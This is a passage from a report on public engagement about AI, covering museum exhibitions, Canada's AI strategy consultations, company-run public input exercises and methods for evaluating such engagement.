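Funding also affects the story an exhibition tells. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter about chatbots that deliberately play unreliable historical narrators, points out that museums depend on public authorities and wealthy donors. Funders often want museums to try the latest technology, particularly to attract young people, but they may be less keen on an exhibit that prompts visitors to question it. The chapter dates from May 2026, when newspapers were reporting a public backlash against AI, so a museum could now offend people by seeming too enthusiastic as well as too critical. Before signing a funding agreement, a museum should get the sponsor to agree in writing that the curators have the final say over the text.

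### Showing software that has no visible form

Designers have relied on few images for intelligent machines. In Geisler's *Interview with Dunne & Raby*, Fiona Raby calls it "amazing" how narrow the range of materials and forms used for robots is, and Anthony Dunne says that the word "robot" now makes him think of software bots. Software bots are much harder to display in an exhibition than physical robots.

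One solution is to show what goes into the software. DataBites, one of three prototypes that Darabipourshiraz and colleagues built, gives visitors physical pizza toppings and sandwich fillings. Visitors assemble six examples under a camera and press a button marked "Train". The computer learns from only those six pictures, then sorts a new set of pizzas and sandwiches on the wall. If a visitor makes only pepperoni pizzas, the results may be poor, and the visitor can see which examples caused the problem.

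An exhibition can also show the people who prepare the data. Hito Steyerl's video *Mechanical Kurds*, part of *New Humans*, shows Kurdish workers labelling objects in drone pictures, which companies then use to train AI. Visitors who thought AI ran by itself learn that it depends on low-paid workers.

An exhibition can also show a consequence of AI. In Maljur, Novak and colleagues' *AI Exploratorium*, a German exhibition kit unconnected with the San Francisco museum, teenagers train a model to recognise a fictional man called Jonas. They run it on pictures from surveillance cameras and stick pins in a city map wherever it finds him. The line of pins is cheaper than a plastic head with glowing eyes and gives a much better idea of what facial recognition does.

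Exhibits about the distant future are harder to make in this way, because the data and the workers don't exist yet. Speculative design is useful here, as long as the object shows an ordinary consequence and not just a machine.

Museums also have to decide whether to use AI to make the exhibition. In a survey of American museum-goers, the American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) found that over 70% wanted no AI use in exhibitions. Another 19% accepted it for brainstorming text but not for writing the final version, and 9% had no concerns. Fewer respondents, 43%, objected to AI use in emails and general website text. The survey covered people who already visit museums, but they are the people who will read the labels. An exhibition about AI can display AI-written text, as the Misalignment Museum did, and still have a person write the explanation beside it, but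 the label should make clear which text is AI-written.

### Letting visitors answer back

A comment book is the simplest way for visitors to answer. *The influence of visitor-based social contextual information on visitors' museum experience* cites research suggesting that comment books can start a public debate, and that most museums have paid little attention to them. This may be partly because of the question museums ask. Asking what people thought of the exhibition will mostly bring compliments and complaints about the facilities. A question like "What should software never decide in this city?" would produce answers that people outside the museum could use.

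The AI Exploratorium kit collects opinions as people move around. Each participant gets a card with one statement per challenge, and uses coloured stickers to mark their opinion of each statement at the start and again after finishing that challenge. The museum can then see whether the challenge of tracking Jonas changed anyone's view of surveillance, without needing an exit questionnaire. Participants can keep their cards as souvenirs, so the museum should photograph the cards before people leave.

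Walls of sticky notes are more popular than closed boxes, but visitors read the wall before they write, so the first few notes can influence later ones. A museum that wants independent answers should collect them in a closed box and display a selection later. If it mainly wants visitors to talk to each other, the wall is better.

The New Real's pavilions included a "pop-up research hub", where researchers gathered video, text and drawings, interviewed visitors, ran surveys and observed people. Offering several ways to respond is sensible, because a seven-year-old or somebody with little English may find drawing easier. The New Real says this work could bring public insight into the development of technology, but its account gives no example of a developer changing something because of what a visitor said.

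### Staff on the gallery floor

Staff can ask visitors questions that go unanswered on signs. At Knowledge Net, another of the three prototypes, visitors build a small network of facts, such as "Filbert is blue", and watch the character Filbert change. A sign had a question about what would happen if two characters liked each other. Only two of the 22 children the researchers interviewed about the exhibit read the question aloud, and they then just tried it. None of the 22 made a prediction aloud. If a member of staff had asked "What do you think he'll do?" before the child touched the screen, the child would probably have made a prediction.

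Seven boys aged 12 to 14 tried the AI Exploratorium kit in March 2025. At first they asked the facilitators for help instead of reading the instructions, but became more independent as they went on. The group was tiny, but its behaviour suggests putting staff near the first exhibit if there aren't enough for the whole room.

Visitors appreciate staff too. At an art exhibition described in *Art-induced psychological well-being*, visitors rated the educator who accompanied them above every other part of the visit. In *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?*, Upton (2026) credits conversations with trusted local people for the success of Demystifying AI, a programme Upton managed at 15 British science and discovery centres. Visitors talked about monitoring wildlife in Devon, met robotics scientists in Edinburgh and examined fake images in Newcastle. Neither source compares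 the same displays with and without staff, so they are stronger evidence that people like being accompanied than that it changes what they learn.

Upton reports that some visitors arrived worried about losing their jobs. Staff should practise discussing this worry before the opening. They should be able to say that experts disagree and explain roughly why, without trying to reassure everyone. A researcher from a local university can help, but one who builds AI systems may find it hard to discuss whether anyone should build them.

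### Exhibitions that travel

Civil society organisations rarely have a museum, but they can take an exhibition to places where people already go. Tactical Tech, a Berlin non-profit, opened The Glass Room in New York in 2016 and in London the following year. It looked like an upmarket electronics shop, but nothing was for sale. One exhibit was a set of books listing millions of leaked passwords alphabetically, so visitors could look up their own. Tactical Tech also produced a portable version for libraries, schools and community groups. The Glass Room was more about personal data than future AI, but a tenants' association could use the same shop format for an exhibition about AI agents or automated letting decisions.

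The AI Exploratorium kit is even easier to move. Its designers made the files and software easy to download and print, and wanted non-experts to be able to maintain the kit. It includes a card game with 37 deepfake faces and 38 photographs of real people, which players sort in 30 seconds. A youth club could run the game on one table. The pilot group played it repeatedly and, according to the designers, got better at spotting fakes, though practising on older deepfakes may make players overconfident about spotting newer ones.

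The Association of Science and Discovery Centres coordinated Demystifying AI nationally, but each centre designed its own activities around local people and industries. This takes more work than sending the same panels to 15 towns, but it makes the exhibition more relevant, and the local partner remains after the exhibition ends.

The organisation that makes a travelling exhibition usually has a point of view, so it should name itself and its funders on the first panel. A library that hosts the exhibition can then invite somebody who disagrees to give a talk.

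### What visitors learn and whether they change their minds

Darabipourshiraz and colleagues tested their three prototypes for two days at a large science museum in the American Midwest. They interviewed 29 children aged 10 to 14, each about one to three exhibits. In the third exhibit, LuminAIx, visitors dance with an AI figure that copies and varies their moves. The researchers scored the answers as 0 (inadequate), 1 (partial), 2 (adequate) or 3 (excellent).

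| Exhibit | Question, shortened | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DataBites | What are some of the steps in teaching a computer to tell pizzas from sandwiches? | 0.71 |
| DataBites | How did your examples affect the AI? | 0.92 |
| DataBites | What if you gave it only one type of pizza or sandwich? | 1.46 |
| Knowledge Net | What would the AI do with false information about you? | 1.48 |
| LuminAIx | How did the AI know those dance moves? | 2.11 |
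| LuminAIx | How did it choose its moves at the dance party? | 1.44 |

Most children understood that their input affected the AI's output, but they had much more trouble understanding how. Of the 24 children asked about DataBites, 17 knew that their examples had an effect, but only four mentioned that the AI learns from patterns. The researchers call DataBites "fairly successful" at teaching that AI learns from labelled data, which seems generous because the average answer showed slightly less than partial understanding.

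The children liked DataBites, however. Visitors spent an average of 3.6 minutes there, and 18 of the 24 children said they wanted to learn more about how AI works. Half mentioned making food that meant something to them, such as a burger they had eaten with their parents, but these children did no better on the relevant questions than the rest. An exhibit can evidently hold children's interest without improving their understanding, so a museum that measures only enjoyment or time spent won't know whether children learned anything.

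The LuminAIx results bear on the old worry about humanlike machines. The eight children who described the dancer in both human and mechanical terms scored 2.03 on average, compared with 1.8 for the five who used only mechanical terms and 1.44 for the four who used only human terms. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but perhaps a museum can use a humanlike figure if the exhibit also shows how the figure works.

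The researchers interviewed the children only afterwards, because testing them first would have interrupted the visit. The children may therefore have already learned some of the correct answers at school or home. They also received a $10 gift card for each exhibit they discussed, which may have made them less critical of it.

At Adventures in AI, researchers gave microphones to 17 groups of visitors (52 people) and recorded about 20 hours of conversation. They also observed 28 groups over three days. They identified seven kinds of behaviour: questioning, consuming, creating, explaining, connecting, predicting and evaluating. At This or That, taking photographs gave people an easy way to start, quick feedback encouraged them to experiment, and the log helped the keenest visitors test theories about what the AI was detecting. These preliminary findings help a designer who wants visitors to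 make predictions, but the recordings can't show whether anyone understood AI better a week later.

Studies of attitudes give mixed results. For a master's thesis, *Illuminating Perspectives*, Remie (2024) surveyed visitors to the 2023–24 Amsterdam Light Festival, which displayed more than 20 artworks about technology and AI. Remie expected the artworks to make people more positive about AI. Of the 782 participants, 168 completed both the survey before the visit and the one after it. Their attitudes and emotions towards AI didn't change significantly.

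With 168 people, the study would probably have detected a moderate average change but could have missed a small one. It could also have missed changes that cancelled out, if some visitors left feeling more positive and others more alarmed. The people who completed both questionnaires, which had 71 questions in total, may not be typical of people out walking on a winter evening. Even so, the thesis is a useful warning against assuming that art about AI changes people's minds just because they look at it.

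Demystifying AI reports much larger changes. More than 70,000 people took part in over 1,000 events and activities in the first four months of 2026. The share who saw AI as a public benefit rose from 52% to 68%, and the share with negative perceptions fell from 32% to 10%. If both pairs of figures come from the same question, the share in neither group rose from 16% to 22%, so some of the fall in negative perceptions was a shift to neutral views.

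The staff and local partners may explain why the science centres saw a change and the light festival didn't, but the programmes also differed in their audiences and questions. Upton's article names an independent evaluator but doesn't report how many people answered, whether the same people answered both times, or what happened to similar people who stayed at home. It also presents the more favourable attitudes as a success. But a museum that wants an informed public should be just as satisfied if visitors learn about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition and leave more worried.

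Experiments could help curators decide what to emphasise. After the study of nine exhibitions, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies ran an online experiment in 2024 and a field study in a museum in 2025. Both tested how adding critical messages or examples of everyday use to information about AI affected people's attitudes and their interest in the subject. The Center's account of the project describes the design but not the results, so curators can't yet learn from it whether either approach works or which works better.

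### Building in a route to a decision

An exhibition can reach many people and start a discussion, but it seldom gives visitors any influence over a decision. Model Machines, for instance, had industry leaders in its audience but no reported way for visitors to raise anything with them. A museum that wants visitors to have influence has to find a decision-maker while it is still planning the displays.

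An exhibition can brief people for a discussion. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, a study of American attitudes to deepfakes, used exhibits and public programmes at the MIT Museum in 2022 and 2023 to bring together three focus groups with very different levels of familiarity with the technology. The groups were convened for research, but a council could use the same arrangement to get advice.

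Suppose a city council will decide in October whether software may analyse footage from the cameras on its buses. The city museum is planning an exhibition about AI from April to July. It could proceed like this:

1. In January, the council's transport officer tells the museum what the council can still change and agrees to reply in writing to visitors' suggestions.
2. The museum builds one exhibit around the decision. Visitors sit in a bus seat facing a screen, which reads: "Passenger in seat 14 may be drunk. Driver alerted."
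3. A card asks, "Under what conditions, if any, should the council allow this?" Visitors put it in a box and can add a phone number if they would like to discuss the question.
4. In July, the museum picks 12 of these people by lottery and recruits another 12 at bus stops, choosing people who haven't seen the exhibition. It pays all 24 to see the exhibit and spend three hours discussing it with the officer.
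5. The museum sends the council the conditions they propose, their objections and a selection of the cards.

If 30,000 people visit and one in fifty fills in a card, the museum will have 600 cards. The council may find conditions in them that it hasn't considered. One visitor might ask who else sees the alert, and another might point out that her brother has cerebral palsy and people often think he is drunk. As with any open call, the answers can't show what proportion of the city supports the software.

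The 12 people from the bus stops matter because museum visitors may not take the bus much. Meeting them in the gallery also lets the officer see where they laugh, hesitate or misunderstand the screen, details that would probably be missing from a report.

If a campaign group can't find a council willing to take part, it can still hold a travelling exhibition in the bus station during the month before the vote and invite the councillors by name. Each visitor can take a postcard addressed to their own councillor, with the question printed on it and space for an answer.

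The museum's exhibition will have closed by the time the council decides, so the reply should go up in the entrance hall and, if the council agrees, inside the buses.

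## Taking the results to people who can act on them

The museum can display a reply in its entrance hall only because the transport officer promised one in January, before anybody had built an exhibit. Most public engagements on AI have no such promise. The organiser publishes a report and sends it to several people, none of whom has to act on it.

### From a recommendation to a decision

The results should go to a named recipient with the power to make the change. "The government" is too broad, because nobody in it will feel responsible for answering. The recipient should also agree, preferably before the engagement starts, to reply by a certain date.

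The recommendations have to be specific enough to accept or reject. A ministry can agree that AI should be transparent without changing anything. If the recommendation is "By 1 March, publish a list of every AI system the ministry uses to decide benefit claims", the ministry needs a reason to refuse, and if it agrees, anyone can check after the deadline whether it published the list.

A useful reply gives reasons for rejecting any recommendation and names an official and a date for each one it accepts. Someone outside, usually a charity or union with paid staff, then has to ask what happened.

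Participants often hear that they "had an impact", which can mean three different things. They have been heard if a decision-maker read or listened to what they said, as when an NTIA employee read every comment on AI accountability. They have been cited if an official document mentions them. A citation is easy to check but takes the government little effort. They have changed the outcome only if the decision would otherwise have been different. This is much harder to show, because officials may have wanted the same thing already or heard it from others, as with NTIA and the Institute for Advanced Study working group. Comparing the final text with a draft from before the engagement helps.

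Ireland has shown how a promise to respond can work. In 2016 its parliament passed a resolution setting up a citizens' assembly on abortion and other subjects, which committed the government to answer each recommendation and give a timetable for any referendum it accepted. The assembly voted in 2017 for a more liberal abortion law, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly could only make recommendations, but at each stage someone had to consider them.

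Recommendations can still change before anyone acts on them. A later Irish assembly recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government put weaker wording to a referendum in 2024, and voters rejected it.

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has repeatedly called for a citizens' assembly on the subject, which suggests that the government did not act on the first call. The request is specific and clearly directed at the government, but the committee can only recommend an assembly. If the government had to answer by a public deadline, it would at least have to explain a refusal.

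### Canada's 30-day sprint

On 26 September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced an expert task force and a 30-day "national sprint" to help shape a new AI strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the speed of technological change and the need to secure the country's digital sovereignty as its reasons.

The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by Canada's industry department, ISED, reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The consultation was the department's largest ever. The task force's 28 members also produced 32 reports, and nearly 300 other papers and letters arrived.

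Three of the 26 questions concerned safety and public trust, and another three concerned security. The other 20 covered research, adoption, commercialisation, investment, skills and infrastructure, including one on what support would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium". There was no question about whether AI should stay out of some fields, so respondents who thought it should had to say so when answering a different question.

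Like any open call, the sprint attracted a skewed group. Information technology workers made up 35% of the 1,860 respondents who named a sector. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of the roughly 3,100 respondents who gave a location. Alex Kohut, a pollster quoted in a Canadian Press report on CJME, thought the long questionnaire, with its compulsory open-ended questions, had probably made some people give up.

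On the last day of the sprint, civil society groups and academics published an open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite what they called a leading questionnaire, and add task force members who could speak about human rights and the harm AI does. They refused to take part and announced their own consultation. The letter began with more than 160 signatories and eventually had 275.

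CUPE (2025), a public-sector union with a staff member on the task force, also complained that the timetable left underrepresented groups too little time to consult their networks.

When the groups launched their alternative in January, ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) also objected that AI was assessing the responses "rather than public officials". This was an overstatement. ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort answers into themes, and staff checked the work at several stages. ISED also took passages of its summary directly from the models' output.

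ISED reports that the system put answers in the right category at least 90% of the time, so up to 6,460 of the 64,600 answers could have been miscategorized. Errors on that scale wouldn't hide a common demand, but they might hide an unusual one. ISED did take outside advice on finding minority views. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, told meadowlakeNOW that sorting responses was a valid use of AI, but she worried that a system might treat polished industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people afraid for their jobs. Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force, which made the process look worse.

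Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the summary also made the experts sound more united than they were. Geist, also a law professor, had two AI systems summarise the 32 task force reports and compared the results with the government's version. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. The government's summary presented trust as an aim they all shared. Geist asked the systems specifically for disagreements, so they were bound to find more, but a minister choosing between those positions needs to know that they conflict.

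### The People's Consultation on AI

The People's Consultation on AI opened on 21 January 2026 as an alternative to Canada's 30-day sprint. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to take part: a basic submission, an advanced one for people with expertise, and a small local gathering. Jesi Carson (2026), in *People's Consultation on AI*, adds that organisers supplied an adaptable template and guide for running local meetings. Carson was about to facilitate one of these meetings, so her account is sympathetic.

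Groups used the materials in different ways. Telecommunities Canada's *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026) combines members' online answers with a discussion on Zoom. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the AI Ethical Futures Lab held a meeting where people suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments of public-sector systems. A Vancouver parents' group complained that public conversation about AI treated the technology as inevitable.

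The consultation closed on 23 March, eight days later than planned. On 30 March the lawyer Cynthia Khoo emailed the 65 submissions to the prime minister, the industry minister and Solomon, with copies to other ministers, parliamentary committees and officials. Marita (2026), who had worked on one of the submissions, forwarded the email to colleagues and noted that 12 of the 65 came from local "micro-consultations".

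Khoo's email went to named recipients but asked only for an acknowledgement, "if possible". The submissions were attached in two compressed files, without a list of shared demands. An official who opened them would have had to work out what 65 sets of participants wanted, when the strategy was probably well advanced. A single page with five demands, addressed to Solomon and asking for an answer by 30 April, would have been harder to ignore.

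ICLMG (2026), a civil liberties coalition that helped launch the consultation, made demands in its own submission that a minister could accept or reject one by one. It asked for an independent regulator, rules that also bind national security agencies, and bans on a list of uses, including social scoring and software that infers emotions at work or school.

### What appeared in the strategy

The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. In his introduction to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), Solomon cites more than 11,000 submissions and the task force, and says the strategy reflects Canadians' voices. The document doesn't mention the People's Consultation. The table compares the strategy with demands from ISED's summary of the sprint and ICLMG's submission.

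| Demand | Source | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | Both | A new consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy |
| Clear disclosure of AI use | Sprint | Work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content |
| Certification based on risk | Sprint | A "Trusted AI" certification programme, with no stated duty to take part |
| Independent audits | Sprint | No compulsory audits; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
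| Strict liability laws | Sprint | No liability law for AI, but a promise to hold those responsible for online harms accountable |
| Consent and payment for creators | Sprint | $50 million to help creators use AI; no rule on consent or payment |
| Independent AI regulator | ICLMG | None |
| Banned uses of AI | ICLMG | None |
| No exemption for national security | ICLMG | No such rule; faster deployment of AI with police and intelligence agencies |

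Apart from the promised privacy and online safety laws, the government mostly took up demands that would make people more willing to use AI. It left out most demands that would let someone stop a company or agency from using AI. NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), a union's response five days later, welcomes the statement that workers should help shape AI in their workplaces but says the necessary laws and regulations are missing.

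Not every match in the table can be credited to the sprint. An earlier government had already tried to pass a new privacy law, and members of the task force also proposed trust labels. The documents cite sprint participants but not the People's Consultation, and they don't identify a decision that the participants' answers changed.

The government had also chosen its general direction beforehand. "Scaling Canadian champions" was a heading in the October questionnaire and is a chapter title in the strategy. Many respondents had urged caution and warned of an AI bubble, but the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It treats the public's low trust as an obstacle to that target.

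### The government's case for speed and scale

Solomon defended the process before a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He argued that AI moves too fast for a slow consultation, and that software had cut the analysis from at least eight months to eight days. He said that the AI summaries were "not determinative" and that he had read the task force's reports himself, and he promised more consultations. His spokesman told the Canadian Press that the questionnaire was one channel alongside roundtables and continuing talks with unions, researchers and civil society.

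This case is reasonable. Even a well-designed consultation can't influence a decision that has already been made, and the sprint collected answers from over 11,000 people, compared with 65 submissions to the People's Consultation. Some of those submissions represented whole groups, but the organisers recruited largely through advocacy networks, so the submissions are no better a guide to public opinion than the sprint's answers.

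The timetable is harder to defend. In September Solomon promised the strategy by the end of the year, but in December he put it off until 2026 without giving a reason, according to Global News' *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). The strategy appeared 216 days after the questionnaire closed. The extension that critics wanted would have used 94 of those days and left four months for drafting. The answers could be analysed in eight days, which was a reason to give people longer to write them. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa points out that short deadlines favour those with time and resources, and that the public got no extension even though the task force's reports didn't come out until February.

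The government couldn't have known all this in October, but it could have reopened the questionnaire in December.

At the committee hearing, Luc Thériault, an opposition member, asked how many of the letter's 160 signatories Solomon had met. Solomon replied that he wasn't aware of their names. The exchange did more than the email to put the government's treatment of its critics on record, at no cost to the campaign. Groups planning a similar exercise would benefit from finding an opposition member early who is willing to ask such questions.

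Canada's prime minister has set up a National Council on AI, and AI by All's open letter *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* (October 2026) calls for permanent civil society representation on it. A seat would give civil society a regular chance to ask about unanswered recommendations, though its representative could easily lose every vote.

### When the decision-holder is a company

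An AI company that consults the public about its own model can act on the answers without persuading anyone else. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes on short statements and added 1,127 statements of their own.

The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the popular ones as principles. They then trained a small model by having it judge possible answers against these principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own version. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people.

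The resulting model showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two performed about equally well in mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful. The experiment showed that a developer could train a model on publicly drafted principles without making it noticeably worse. But the organisers chose which statements to keep, and the model was a research prototype.

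When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, which called for being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This is uptake in the strict sense, because a reader can trace the idea from the public's votes to a released model. However, it was one of dozens of principles, and Anthropic chose which one to add.

OpenAI went further in explaining its choices, and gave more detail than most governments do when they respond to a consultation on AI. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* compared the views of about 1,000 people in several countries with the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages where the two differed, and explained why it wasn't adopting some other suggestions, including one about political content tailored to individuals.

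Both companies asked about a model's behaviour, which they can adjust fairly easily. Neither exercise let participants decide whether the company should build a more powerful model or when to release it. Stanford's industry forum on AI agents had a similar limit. The public also has no equivalent of Thériault inside a company, so a promise to respond depends on the company still wanting to keep it.

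### Is participation used to legitimise settled decisions?

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned of "participation-washing". A company can call a system participatory because it held a workshop or because people labelled the system's data, often for little or no pay. This makes the system look more legitimate without giving those people any control. Sloane and colleagues wanted developers to recognise such work as labour, and to build long-term relationships with communities instead of consulting them once.

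Pandey and Saxena (2026) make a newer version of this criticism in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, arguing that public agencies fall into a "legibility trap". To prove that it has consulted people, an agency needs records such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. These records have an obvious place for a comment like "make the form clearer" but not for "don't build this". The objection therefore tends to be left out, even if every official means well, and the agency can still truthfully say that it consulted the community.

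Pandey and Saxena base this on 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they find that designing and buying a tool for screening child welfare cases had narrowed the choices before engagement began. In Detroit, a well-documented process on police surveillance changed nothing. Participation partly escaped the trap in Oakland, which has one of the country's strongest laws on public control of police surveillance. However, the law has an exception for urgent circumstances, which organisers immediately recognised as a loophole.

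They argue that being ignored also harms people. The Detroit campaigner Tawana Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of opposing facial recognition. Organisers are likely to face some anger if they keep inviting the same community to workshops without responding to what it said at earlier ones.

The theory explains the Canadian case rather well. Respondents distrusted AI, and the government recorded their distrust as a barrier to adoption. The theory is also awkward for anyone who recommends, as the guides generally do, that participants write demands officials can process. But three cases selected to illustrate different parts of a theory can't show how common the trap is, and documents can't show what officials said to each other. Pandey and Saxena also treat Oakland's partial success as a refinement of the theory and not as evidence against it, which makes it hard to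 say what would count against the theory.

Published records also help critics. Because ISED included the demand for independent audits in its published summary, anyone can see that the strategy omits it. Without the summary, the government could have claimed that nobody had asked for audits. Critics can also express refusal in a form that officials can process, as ICLMG did with its list of uses to ban.

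Defenders of consultation can add that a government may reject advice for good reasons. Ministers answer to voters, and neither 11,300 volunteers nor 65 submissions can be taken to represent the country. This is a fair defence of rejecting advice, but it doesn't justify failing to respond to it. The defence is also weaker when polls support the rejected advice. In an August 2025 Leger poll, 85% of Canadians thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use.

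Refusing to take part also has a drawback. ISED's summary reports many calls for regulation despite the boycott, but it contains nothing like ICLMG's list of banned uses. Nobody can tell whether the list would have remained after the sorting if ICLMG had submitted it in October.

### Telling the two apart

An outsider can't see a minister's intentions but can usually answer these questions from public documents:

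- **Could people say no?** The phrase "if any" in a question is a good sign. Asking only how to speed up adoption is a bad one.
- **What had the organiser already decided?** Look for signed contracts, announced targets and speeches from before the engagement. Organisers can legitimately consult on details after settling the main question, as long as they say so.
- **Which recommendations did the decision-holder reject?** A reply that accepts everything probably promises very little.
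- **Did the organiser give up something it wanted?** San José removed homeless encampments from its detection list after residents objected. A new paragraph about listening would have cost the city nothing.
- **Can critics check the summary?** They need the original answers, or at least the reports behind it.

By these signs, Canada's sprint was a real consultation about details, held after the government had settled on rapid adoption. It did well on the last question, since ISED published the task force's reports and a dataset of the public's answers, but badly on the third, because the government never listed what it had rejected. Anyone who answered the questionnaire can still write to Solomon, quote the request for independent audits from his department's summary, and ask him to explain the government's decision on it.

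## Planning an evaluation

An organiser who wants to know what members of a citizens' panel thought before they met has to ask them at the time, so the organiser needs to plan the evaluation before sending the invitations. Documents can still be compared later if they survive, as Canada's AI strategy and the questionnaire that preceded it do.

Few organisers evaluate their work thoroughly. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) reports that the most common form of evaluation is asking members what they thought, at 67%, compared with 17% for academic analysis and 7% for independent evaluation. Evaluation is little better in science outreach. *Quantum at a Music Festival* (Koeman, Romp and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 128 publicly funded projects in Switzerland, of which only 11 (8.6%) measured knowledge and attitudes both before and after.

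### Writing a theory of change

A theory of change sets out in writing the steps by which activities are expected to lead to effects, so that an evaluation can test each step. It is easiest for organisers to work backwards from the change they want, asking what would have to happen just before each step, until they reach something they can do themselves. They then note what evidence would show whether each step led to the next, and when that evidence will be available.

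Vague outcomes make an evaluation hard to plan. Oman and Cannizzaro, in *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, list five intended outcomes for the UK's Public Voices in AI programme. One is that policy documents and industry codes cite more evidence about the public's views, and an evaluator can count those citations. Another is that the programme "has demonstrated good practice" in engaging underrepresented communities, which an evaluator can't check until someone defines good practice. The programme also wanted to reach AI researchers, developers and policymakers who weren't yet committed to responsible AI. An evaluator would have to seek out those people, because the audience at a launch event is probably already convinced.

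For example, a council that must decide by March whether to put a chatbot on its repairs line might select 40 tenants by lottery to meet over two weekends in November.

| Link | Evidence | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery produces a panel that resembles the council's tenants | Members' age, disability and first language, compared with tenancy records | Before the first meeting |
| The briefing helps members understand what a chatbot gets wrong | The same five factual questions at the start and the end | Within a week |
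| Members listen to one another's reasons | An observer's notes; a confidential survey | Within a week |
| The housing director can answer the recommendations | A written reply to each one | Within a month |
| The recommendations change the decision | The officers' draft from before the panel, compared with what councillors adopt | Within a year |
| Tenants get a better repairs service | Repair times, complaints, and how many callers reach a person | A year after the service starts |

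Positive survey responses on the last afternoon cover only the third row. If each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be about 26%. So the panel could go well at most stages and still be unlikely to improve anyone's repairs.

Each link also rests on assumptions. The fifth, for example, assumes that the council hasn't already signed a contract with a chatbot supplier. Writing out the chain could lead somebody to ask about this in September, which would make the evaluation useful even before it collects any data.

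An exhibition needs a different chain from activities to outcomes. At the city museum's bus exhibit, which opens in April, visitors sit in front of a screen displaying a message that the passenger in seat 14 may be drunk. The council decides in October whether to allow software that flags passengers in this way.

| Link | Evidence | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors stop at the bus seat | An observer's record of who stops and for how long | First week |
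| They understand that the software can misjudge people | Answers to "Why might this alert be wrong?" as they leave | First week |
| They suggest conditions for using it | The cards in the box, sorted by condition | First month |
| They remember the problem later | The same question by email | A month after the visit |
| The council takes up some of the conditions | The officer's reply; the draft rules compared with the final ones | Within a year |

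The first-week checks are especially valuable here because the museum still has about three months to act on the results. If most people walk past the seat, staff can move it nearer the entrance. By contrast, a panel's organiser who finds out on the last day that members misunderstood the briefing can't do much about it.

Organisers tend to miss the one-year checks because the staff have moved on and the money has run out. A long grant makes these checks easier. Manchester Metropolitan University's *PEAS in PODs* (2025) summarises the evaluation of a community engagement programme on data and AI that ran in Greater Manchester from 2022 to 2025. A programme of that length can return to its first participants before the grant ends. A shorter one has to set aside a few days' pay for someone to do the follow-up.

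### Rowe and Frewer's criteria

A theory of change covers what an engagement is supposed to achieve, but an evaluator also needs a standard for how well the organiser ran it. Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer, who studied how the public takes part in decisions about risk, published the best-known criteria in 2000. They concentrated on the process because the quality of the result is hard to judge when there is no correct answer to compare a panel's recommendations with.

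The criteria fall into two groups. Acceptance criteria concern whether the wider public would see the exercise as legitimate, and process criteria concern whether it was competently designed. The questions below are paraphrases.

| Group | Criterion | What an evaluator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Representativeness | Do participants broadly resemble the people the decision affects? |
| Acceptance | Independence | Did the people running it have no stake in the answer? |
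| Acceptance | Early involvement | Were the basic choices still open when participants arrived? |
| Acceptance | Influence | Did the results have a real effect on policy? |
| Acceptance | Transparency | Can outsiders see how participants reached their conclusions? |
| Process | Resources | Did participants have enough information, time and access to experts? |
| Process | Task definition | Did they know what they had to produce and what it was for? |
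| Process | Structured decision-making | Did the method help them get from discussion to a conclusion, and show how they did it? |
| Process | Cost-effectiveness | Was the result worth the money compared with a cheaper method? |

An exercise can do well on one group of criteria and badly on the other. If the chatbot's supplier ran the tenants' panel, the briefing and facilitation might be excellent, but other tenants would have good reason to distrust the result.

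The criteria can also conflict. Providing interpreters makes a panel more representative but also more expensive. Involving people early makes it harder to give them a clear task, particularly for AI systems that don't exist yet, because less is known about what they are deciding. The organiser should therefore state beforehand which criteria matter most. Otherwise it will be tempting to emphasise the ones that turned out well.

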